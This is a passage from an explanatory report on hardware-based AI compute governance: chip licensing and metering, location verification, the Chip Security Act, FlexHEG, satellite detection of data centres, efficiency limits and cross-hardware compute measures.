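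The argument is much more convincing for small devices that learn while in use, such as a heart monitor that adapts to its wearer. No training threshold would cover these devices anyway. But the EU's rules for high-risk uses require documentation of how a system works and what data it learned from, and documents written at approval may no longer be accurate after the device has been learning for a year.

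For these devices, Kashif and colleagues propose a second measurement, based on a flag that many neuromorphic chips can raise whenever a weight changes:

weight-change ratio = weights changed in a period ÷ total weights

If 1.2 million of the 120 million synapses on a Loihi 2 chip changed in a day, the ratio would be 1%. A sudden jump could reveal that the device had started learning something new or that someone had tampered with it, without the owner having to hand over the weights. However, the ratio ignores the size and importance of each change, so it could rise after a million tiny adjustments that leave the device's behaviour as it was. A few large changes in the right place could alter that behaviour completely, so a low ratio would not be enough to show that the device still behaves as it did when it was approved.

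## Usage meters and location checks built into chips

A regulator who does not want to rely on developers' own figures could use meters built into the chips to measure computation. Some proposals would also make a chip stop when it has used up an allowance, or prove roughly where it is.

### A licence that runs out

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version called offline licensing, which builds on broader proposals by Aarne, Kulp and their colleagues. A chip maker could deliver it as an update to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request a licence by email and load it as a small file.

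Each licence contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key in its firmware. The chip then works through four steps:

1. On starting up, it looks for a signed licence with its own ID and a higher number than any it has used before.
2. It permanently records that number and adds the allowance to a meter.
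3. The meter counts down with each clock cycle.
4. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for 6.4 days at 1.8 gigahertz. A stolen chip would stop working within about a week unless the thief also had a stock of licences for it. If inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them.

The record of used licences is one weak point. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an old copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that a chip can burn only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each 6.4-day licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years. Licences would have to be larger, so a regulator would have to wait longer for a missing chip to stop.

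The H100 already seems to have the main security features this needs, and Petrie thought a firmware version could be ready within a year. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated on-chip metering as needing research, with no working prototype. The paper also describes a later design by Petrie that builds the licence check into the silicon. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential piece of the chip's circuitry and shut that piece down when the allowance ran out.

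### Why a cycle is not a fixed amount of work

A chip that runs at 1.8 gigahertz and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 560,000 operations per cycle. A chip with twice as many arithmetic units running at half the clock speed does about 1.1 million per cycle.

| | Original chip | Half the clock, twice the units |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.8 GHz | 0.9 GHz |
| Peak operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
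| Operations per cycle | 560,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Time that 10¹⁵ cycles last | 6.4 days | 12.9 days |
| Operations in that time, at peak | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

**The same licence permits twice as much work on the slower, more parallel chip.** Suppose a regulator wanted to limit a training run to 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would use about 450,000 of these licences on the original chips. The same number of licences would allow 2 × 10²⁶ operations on the slower chips.

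Existing chips differ by more than this. Nvidia's V100 does about 82,000 operations per cycle and the H100 about 541,000, so the same licence would permit 6.6 times as much work on the newer chip, although their clock speeds are similar.

Cycles work better as a limit on a single model of chip. If the owner of an H100 slows its clock, the licence lasts longer but the maximum number of operations stays the same. The owner may still get more useful work out of the licence, because a slower chip wastes fewer cycles waiting for memory. In Imec's simulation, a fixed number of cycles would have covered about 50% more training at half the clock speed.

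Petrie chose to count cycles for a less demanding purpose, switching chips on or off. A cycle count is a simple proxy for time in use, and a chip with several internal clocks can compare them to detect tampering. For stopping smuggled chips, it hardly matters whether a licence lasts one week or two. Counting cycles becomes a real problem only if someone uses the same meter to enforce a limit on training compute. The method also assumes that a chip has a clock, and Loihi 2's neuron cores have no shared one.

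### Other things a chip could count

The simplest remedy is to set a different allowance for each chip model. Each licence already names its chip, so the regulator could give the slower design 5 × 10¹⁴ cycles instead of 10¹⁵. Both chips would then run for 6.4 days and do the same amount of work at peak. This needs no new hardware, but it relies on an honestly reported figure for operations per cycle, which changes with the bit length.

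The chip could also count something other than cycles. According to a RAND report cited in *Hardware-Level Governance*, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. The next table compares how much work the half-speed design could do with the allowance the original chip needs for a given job. It assumes both designs have the same memory system and the slower one uses 64% as much power as the original, as in the earlier example of two slow units.

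| Allowance counted in | Relative work on the slower design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles, same for every model | 2.0 | Varies with the number of units |
| Cycles, set for each model | 1.0 | Needs honest specifications |
| Operations | 1.0 | Needs a rule for what counts as one |
| Data read from memory | 1.0 | Varies with memory design and number of users |
| Energy | 1.6 | Rewards efficient chips with more work |

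Operations are the best unit for a training limit on digital chips because the law uses the same unit. They are much less useful for spiking chips, where the total can differ by a factor of 40 depending on how operations are counted. The amount of data read from external memory would better indicate how much text a chip generates, but a chip like Groq's, which keeps the model in on-die memory, would read almost nothing from external memory. Even a GPU can generate far more text from the same amount of data read when many users share it.

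Measuring energy doesn't require defining an operation, and an inspector could compare the chip's meter with the site's electricity supply. But an energy-based limit on computation would need updating with every generation of chips.

The existing counters are also easy to tamper with, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes them as good enough for cooperative companies but weak against anyone determined to cheat. A sensible compromise is to record several quantities and check that they agree. An owner who suppressed the operation count would also have to fake the matching energy and memory readings. Petrie proposes cancelling the rest of the licence if a check fails.

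### Proving where a chip is

Location checks avoid most of these problems. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so the chip is probably much closer.

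The processor's architecture has almost no effect on this test. The chip has to sign one short message, and a small security circuit can do that whether the processor uses tensor cores or spiking neurons. A slow circuit can only make the chip look farther away. If signing took 2 milliseconds instead of 1, the maximum distance would grow by 150 kilometres. That might cause a false alarm, but it could not make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore.

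The private key matters much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls it the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could load it onto an ordinary computer near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

The location-check system is cheap by the standards of this field. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that it would need several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building or the person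 using the chip.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In early December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval its supporters needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

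The act may not lead to the signal test. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, and a draft from July 2025, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several that would qualify:

- regular audits at the buyer's site
- certificates from an American company that controls the chips
- location checks through a trusted server
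- other methods that the department approves

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a House committee's version from March 2026 requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. That version also gives the department a year to impose the requirement. The act's coverage of unusual hardware will depend on its list of chips. If officials use the 3A090 thresholds, chips that score below them will need no tracking, even though the test would work on them.

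The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing.

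A later Nvidia announcement partly supports that account. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, and smugglers have no reason to install the software. The requirement will help mainly if Nvidia follows up on chips it has sold that never send it data.

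Offline licensing may also return in a new form. Foster told Reuters before introducing the bill that unlicensed chips should be unable to start up, but the current act covers only tracking. Newsroom America reports that Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence checked before the chip could connect.

### A guard processor beside the chip

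The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would put a second, secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. All instructions and data would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record which data a model trained on, or limit which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could burn fuses that permanently disable the chip.

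With usage meters built into the chips, an owner could prove that a cluster had stayed below a training limit without revealing the model. Governments could also share control by requiring a majority of them to approve each operating licence. Regulators could change the rules through software, which is useful because it is hard to predict what chips will look like in ten years.

FlexHEG is only partly independent of architecture. Its guard processor could limit a chip's connections regardless of how the chip does arithmetic. But to count operations, it would have to interpret the chip's instructions, so a spiking chip would need its own counting rules. Stacked memory could be another obstacle, because on a chip like the DF1000, data moves through tiny, densely packed vertical connections inside the package, where a separate processor would have trouble monitoring it.

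Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. FlexHEG's proposers are confident that some version is feasible but accept that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may be less secure. Nobody has published a figure for how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a guard.

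### Which of the 20 mechanisms depend on architecture

*Hardware-Level Governance* lists 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify claims about it or enforce rules, and rates how ready each one is. It does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical chips, so the grouping below is an inference from its descriptions.

| Dependence on chip design | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Little | Customer identity checks, location tracking, chip registers, remote checks of signed licences, shared control of training runs, physical inspection, cloud access controls, remote disabling |
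| Works, but the figures need converting | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, export controls, compute licensing, network limits, controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs a design for each type of chip | Workload classification, on-chip metering, secure proof of a workload, proof of training, FlexHEG, built-in off-switches |

Of the six mechanisms in the last row, only workload classification is ready for use, and only with cooperative cloud companies. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, memory traffic and the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulates. A spiking chip may perform very few multiply-accumulates.

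Proof of training has a similar problem. A developer saves copies of the model's weights during training, and a checker repeats parts of the run to see whether the results match those copies. Repeating a run is much harder on an analogue chip, whose results vary slightly each time, or on a device that learns from live events.

### Thousands of modules and makers who refuse them

Security hardware needs roughly the same number of transistors on any chip, so it takes up a larger share of a small one. Petrie's later design uses up to 40,000 transistors per security block. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million transistors, equal to 0.5% of those in an H100 but 20% of those in a chip with 2 billion. The small chip could have fewer blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer to defeat.

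A separate FlexHEG module would have the same problem. If each module cost $500 (an illustrative figure), fitting them to 4,100 H100-equivalents of hardware would cost about $800,000 with the chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack and $4.1 million with Huawei's Ascend 950s. Both are affordable for systems of that size. Fitting them to the 56,000 Loihi 2 chips needed just to store DeepSeek's V3 would cost $28 million. One module could guard a whole board of small chips, but it would not monitor the traffic between them.

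Using more chips also makes cheating harder. *Hardware-Level Governance* argues that even a government could not realistically open and edit thousands of chips one by one. An attacker would have to defeat about five times as many modules to free the same amount of computing power on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's. However, the attacker could afford to ruin more of the cheap chips while practising, and could defeat every module at once with a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key.

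Chipmakers outside the scheme are a much bigger problem than the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Governments could insist on them while chipmaking is concentrated in few hands, and the paper's forecast is that this concentration will last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. A working 14-nanometre AI chip from a Chinese factory would weaken that leverage sooner, and the US government cannot order Huawei or Dongfang Suanxin to install a meter.

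Tracking may even push some buyers towards such companies. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it could locate and remotely disable its chips, saying they wanted to protect Chinese users (Fortune, 2025). China might accept a meter under a treaty that applied equally to American chips, but it would probably want to help design the meter.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would work as well for Huawei's chips as for Nvidia's if the host government lets the inspectors in and declares all its sites.

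## Finding AI data centres by their power and heat

Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about. Outside observers looking for unknown sites can't see the chips, but they can often see the electricity supply and cooling equipment. The amount of power and cooling a site needs depends on how much energy its hardware uses per operation, so more efficient chips make a given amount of computing harder to find.

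### What is visible from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The building produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, as rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, which usually run on diesel, form plainer rows along the walls. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, is almost always nearby. American substations are usually open lots of electrical equipment, but Chinese ones are often indoors.

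Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared satellites could identify active data centres because constant computing and cooling keep them in a narrow temperature range all day. They doubt that ordinary satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

Satellites are better at following construction than at finding unknown sites, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains. Construction changes a large area of land over many months, while a finished site looks much the same from month to month. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have been nearly complete until August.

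Observers usually start with documents. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. Local permits are especially useful in the US. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners have to state the number and power of the generators they will install.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity by counting its cooling units. It has a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. Then:

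IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as lighting.

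Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the estimates ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling is hard to analyse from above.

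The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The overheads cover the other parts of each server and equipment such as network switches. An H100's share of its server is 1.275 kilowatts, and multiplying by Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14 raises this to about 1.45 kilowatts. An analyst who doesn't know which chips are inside a data centre has to guess them from the owner's recent purchases.

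The table combines Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and *Google Omaha* (2026) with the computing estimates in Epoch AI's directory.

| Site | Current IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Planned IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | – | 1,531 in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | – |
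| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 395 in 2028 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, presumably because it uses different chips, though the two sets of estimates may also be a few weeks apart. Power is a good way to find large sites, but it allows only a rough comparison of their computing capacity.

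### The power needed for 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieves 40% of that, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and networking.

chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 32,000

IT power = 32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW

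Cooling and other services would raise the total to between 54 and 63 megawatts. Clock speed affects this total only by changing the energy used per operation. Doubling the length of the run would halve the power needed.

The power needed for the same training run already varies considerably with the hardware. At the same utilisation, Nvidia's GB200 racks would need about 26 megawatts and Huawei's CloudMatrix systems about 60. If the developer used 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs do, the GB200 racks would need only 13.

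The run would need 4.5 megawatts if chips and their overheads became ten times as efficient as in the first calculation, and 0.45 megawatts if they became a hundred times as efficient. *How to Catch a GPU* describes what cooling looks like at 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts, which gives a good idea of how visible each run would be.

| Efficiency | IT power | Likely cooling | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
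| As in the first calculation | 45 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Yes |
| 10 times better | 4.5 MW | Mostly air-cooled chillers | Probably not: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 times better | 0.45 MW | A few small outdoor units | No: many ordinary commercial buildings have similar equipment |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI data centre fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual.

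The best direct test comes from an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to fix the detection limit exactly, and someone with better images or more time might find smaller data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* gives the limit for reliable detection as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the physical limit is on a site's power draw, at about 10 megawatts. With chips ten times as efficient, a 10-megawatt site would hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty that relied on satellites to find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need updating as chips became more efficient.

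### How far efficiency could rise

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes almost seven years and a hundredfold gain almost 14. Counting from the H100's introduction in 2022, those gains would arrive in about 2029 and 2036.

Physics will eventually slow this down. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all current chips. Their model adds up the energy for switching transistors and for sending signals along wires:

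energy per operation = Q × S + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch, and S is the number of switches per operation. For the wires, c is the capacitance per metre, L is the average length, N is the number charged per operation, and V is the voltage.

The lower bound on Q starts from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor operating close to this minimum would make too many errors, so Ho and colleagues assumed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They also assumed that a 4-bit operation takes at least 30 switches and perhaps as many as 3,000.

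Ho and colleagues' central estimate for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues pointed out that computers of the time already used only 100 to 10,000 times the thermodynamic minimum per operation, which is a reason to expect efficiency gains to slow.

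If the whole data centre improved as much as its processors, a 200-fold gain would cut the 45-megawatt run to about 0.23 megawatts. If the gain stopped at 50-fold, the bottom of the range, the run would still need 0.9 megawatts. The hundredfold case is therefore physically plausible but not certain.

Other parts of the data centre may not become as efficient as the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each number many times once they have it. Stacked memory and brain-inspired designs shorten the distance that data travels, so they could affect a site's power use more than better arithmetic units would.

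### Logic that saves energy by running slowly

Ho and colleagues left out one technology that could go beyond their limit. An ordinary circuit charges its wires abruptly and then discards the charge as heat. At a fixed voltage, it loses the same amount each time, however slow the clock. Reversible logic avoids erasing information, so Landauer's minimum doesn't apply, and it can return most of the charge to the power supply. To do so, it has to change the voltage gradually (engineers call this adiabatic switching). The standard approximation for the heat lost in one slow step is:

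heat = (R × C ÷ T) × C × V²

R is the circuit's resistance, C is its capacitance and T is the time taken, which must be much longer than R × C. Doubling T halves the heat.

Reversible computing is the strongest link between slow clocks and low power. At a tenth of the speed, a reversible chip would lose a tenth as much energy per operation, so ten times as many chips could do the same work on a tenth of the power. If such a chip matched the H100 at full speed, slowing it tenfold would change the 90-day run from 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts to 320,000 chips and 4.5 megawatts. That assumes the overheads would shrink in proportion, which is optimistic with ten times as many chips to connect.

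Leakage also limits the saving, because a slower circuit leaks for longer during each operation. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that leakage caused less than 2% of a processor's energy use. Taking 2% for a chip at full speed and slowing it by a factor of s gives:

relative energy per operation = 0.98 ÷ s + 0.02 × s

A tenfold slowdown would then cut the energy to 30% of the original, not 10%. Energy would be lowest, at 28%, with a sevenfold slowdown, and slowing down further would increase it. Designers would need transistors that leak much less to get the full benefit.

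Reversible logic would require a substantial redesign of today's devices, so it is unlikely to affect data centres soon. If it were adopted, manufacturers would have to make several times as many chips. That would make the supply chain easier to monitor, although data centres would be harder to identify from their electricity supply.

### Larger sites and less visible runs

A developer can use higher efficiency to do more computing instead of building smaller data centres. So far, developers have done more computing and also added power. The first row of this table comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use* and the second from Epoch AI's record of the largest sites by computing capacity.

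| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of the largest site | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 2 years | 1.4 times |

Dividing the 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing by the 2.3-fold yearly growth in power gives 1.4, the same as the measured gain in chip efficiency. Frontier developers have therefore used all the efficiency gains for more computing, and have also more than doubled their power each year. As long as this continues, satellites should easily find the largest sites.

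Power is a weaker guide to computing capacity when a company upgrades an existing site. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha data centre to have 4.5 times as much computing capacity in 2028 as it has now, but only two thirds more power. Someone who estimated capacity from the cooling equipment and assumed the chips had not changed would miss most of the increase.

For a fixed number of operations, however, the power needed falls as hardware becomes more efficient. If the power needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days started at 45 megawatts in 2022 and fell in line with the efficiency trend, it would drop below 10 megawatts in about 2027. The GB200 figure of 13 megawatts suggests this is realistic. A site built for such a run would soon be too small for satellites to find reliably.

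The power needed to reach a fixed capability falls even faster, which makes that capability harder to detect. If better algorithms also halve the necessary computing every nine months, as in the estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the power needed falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which would take it from 45 to 4.5 megawatts in less than two years.

Other work at a large site can also hide a small run. At 40% utilisation, Abilene's million H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about 34 hours. An observer who saw the whole site clearly from above could not tell whether that run had happened.

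### Searching for undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping known chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to known sites, and finding existing chips at undeclared sites. It concludes that the third task would fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller sites are less distinctive, and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with.

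The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency visiting 1,000 sites a year would need roughly a year for the first group and 10 to 30 years for the second. Even these counts include only buildings that someone has identified as data centres.

Electricity records help narrow the search. Computing equipment tends to draw steady power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. US officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each, so a constant load of 45 megawatts justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a site is training AI.

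Public tracking of AI sites is far from complete. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI prioritises the largest and newest sites, and acknowledges that those below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of capacity. Much of the other 54% may be at sites that are easy to see but not yet in the database.

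Sales records can reduce the number of AI chips that are unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. However, knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal which building they are in.

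Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think power use alone would probably not reveal such a site. Sites this small may matter because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. More than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search for buildings would mostly find data centres that do other work.

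Tracking would work less well if many older factories made AI chips. A government would then need to rely more on satellites and power records, despite their limits. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both approaches.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that a country can use on its own, such as satellites, from those that need another country's permission, such as inspections. Nuclear treaties use the two together. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check it, while intelligence agencies can alert the inspectors to secret facilities.

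*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar combination for data centres, with inspectors using satellite images and news reports to find suspicious places. Suppliers could also provide leads, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for undeclared rooms full of computers.

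### Checks inside a declared site

Once a country has declared a site, inspectors can find out which chips it contains instead of inferring this from the cooling. They can then calculate the maximum number of operations from the site's electricity use much more accurately. It is harder to show that the chips did only what their owner says they did.

Scher and Thiergart describe a bookkeeping method in which the operator records what each chip did and a verifier checks some of the records, for example by rerunning part of the work. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours would not be enough for a prohibited run.

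On a site with 32,000 H100s, accounting for 95% of the chip-hours over 90 days leaves enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below 10²⁶. At Abilene the other 5% would be enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, even in 16-bit arithmetic. **The largest sites are the easiest to find, but they need the most complete records.**

Network monitoring could make these records more trustworthy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing verified devices in a data centre's network. Each device would compute a short code from the data passing through it, without revealing the data. Later, the operator would submit the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries had helped to build and secure. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code and test whether the work had followed the rules. Only the result would leave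 the building.

This would work with many types of chip, since the devices record traffic and don't need to count operations. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install such equipment much faster than new security features inside AI chips, possibly within several months, but they say the cost and difficulty of using it at scale are still unclear. They judge that countries can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could within about five years if they made a serious effort.

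A simpler option is to limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Sending a million tokens of text per second, at 4 bytes each, takes only 4 megabytes per second of bandwidth. Training across groups takes much more. One full set of 16-bit updates for a 405-billion-parameter model is 810 gigabytes, which would take more than 22 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second.

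The size of the group would have to depend on computing power, not on the number of chips. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations on their own. If each chip were a hundred times as fast, the same group could finish in about seven and a half months without sending anything outside.

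## Which measurements hold up across hardware types

If officials base the size of such a group on computing power, they need a unit that works for every kind of chip. Treaty proposals use different units. *How to Catch a GPU* lists limits in total operations, limits in operations per second, and one proposal that would regulate any cluster above 16 H100s. An inspector who found a cluster of DF1000s, the stacked Chinese chips, would have to convert the H100 limit into DF1000s. Sixteen H100s equal about 30 DF1000s by peak 16-bit arithmetic, but only about eight by memory bandwidth.

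Four tests help in choosing a measurement:

- Does the number keep its meaning when the clock speed, stacking or number format changes?
- Can an outsider check it?
- Can a developer know it before training a model?
- Does it track what the model can do?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what is practical to measure. The ratings below are judgements.

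| Measurement | Keeps its meaning | Outsider can check | Known before training | Tracks capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Mostly | With difficulty | Yes | Partly |
| Peak rate × bit length (as in TPP) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Information processed | In theory | Not yet | Partly | Weakly |
| Time on a standard task | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Silicon area or transistor count | No | Yes, at the factory | Yes | Weakly |
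| Memory capacity | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Energy | No | Yes | Roughly | Weakly |
| Spending | Mostly | With an audit | Yes | Partly |
| Tested capability | Yes | If the tests are open | No | Yes |

### Measuring computation in bits

The most ambitious attempt at a measurement that holds up across hardware types is the "Back to Bits" proposal by Hawkins and Vuduc. They argue that a count of floating-point operations mixes up the work a computer does with the format of its numbers. Their alternative borrows from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which measures how much information gets through a channel regardless of what the message means. They treat a computation as a channel between its inputs and outputs.

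The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible value. An 8-bit number has an entropy of 8 bits if all 256 values are equally likely, and zero if everyone already knows the value. The work done by an operation is the mutual information between its inputs and outputs:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the inputs are known. It is zero on a digital chip that makes no errors, so the work equals the entropy of the output.

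Multiplying two 2-bit numbers, each from 0 to 3, is small enough to work out by hand. There are 16 equally likely pairs. Seven of them give 0, two each give 2, 3 and 6, and one each gives 1, 4 and 9. Putting those probabilities into the entropy formula gives:

I = 0.52 + 3 × 0.375 + 3 × 0.25 ≈ 2.4 bits

The inputs held 4 bits, so the multiplication lost 1.6 of them. For example, a product of 0 could have come from any of seven pairs. Asking whether the first number is larger than the second would yield at most 1 bit, because there are only two answers.

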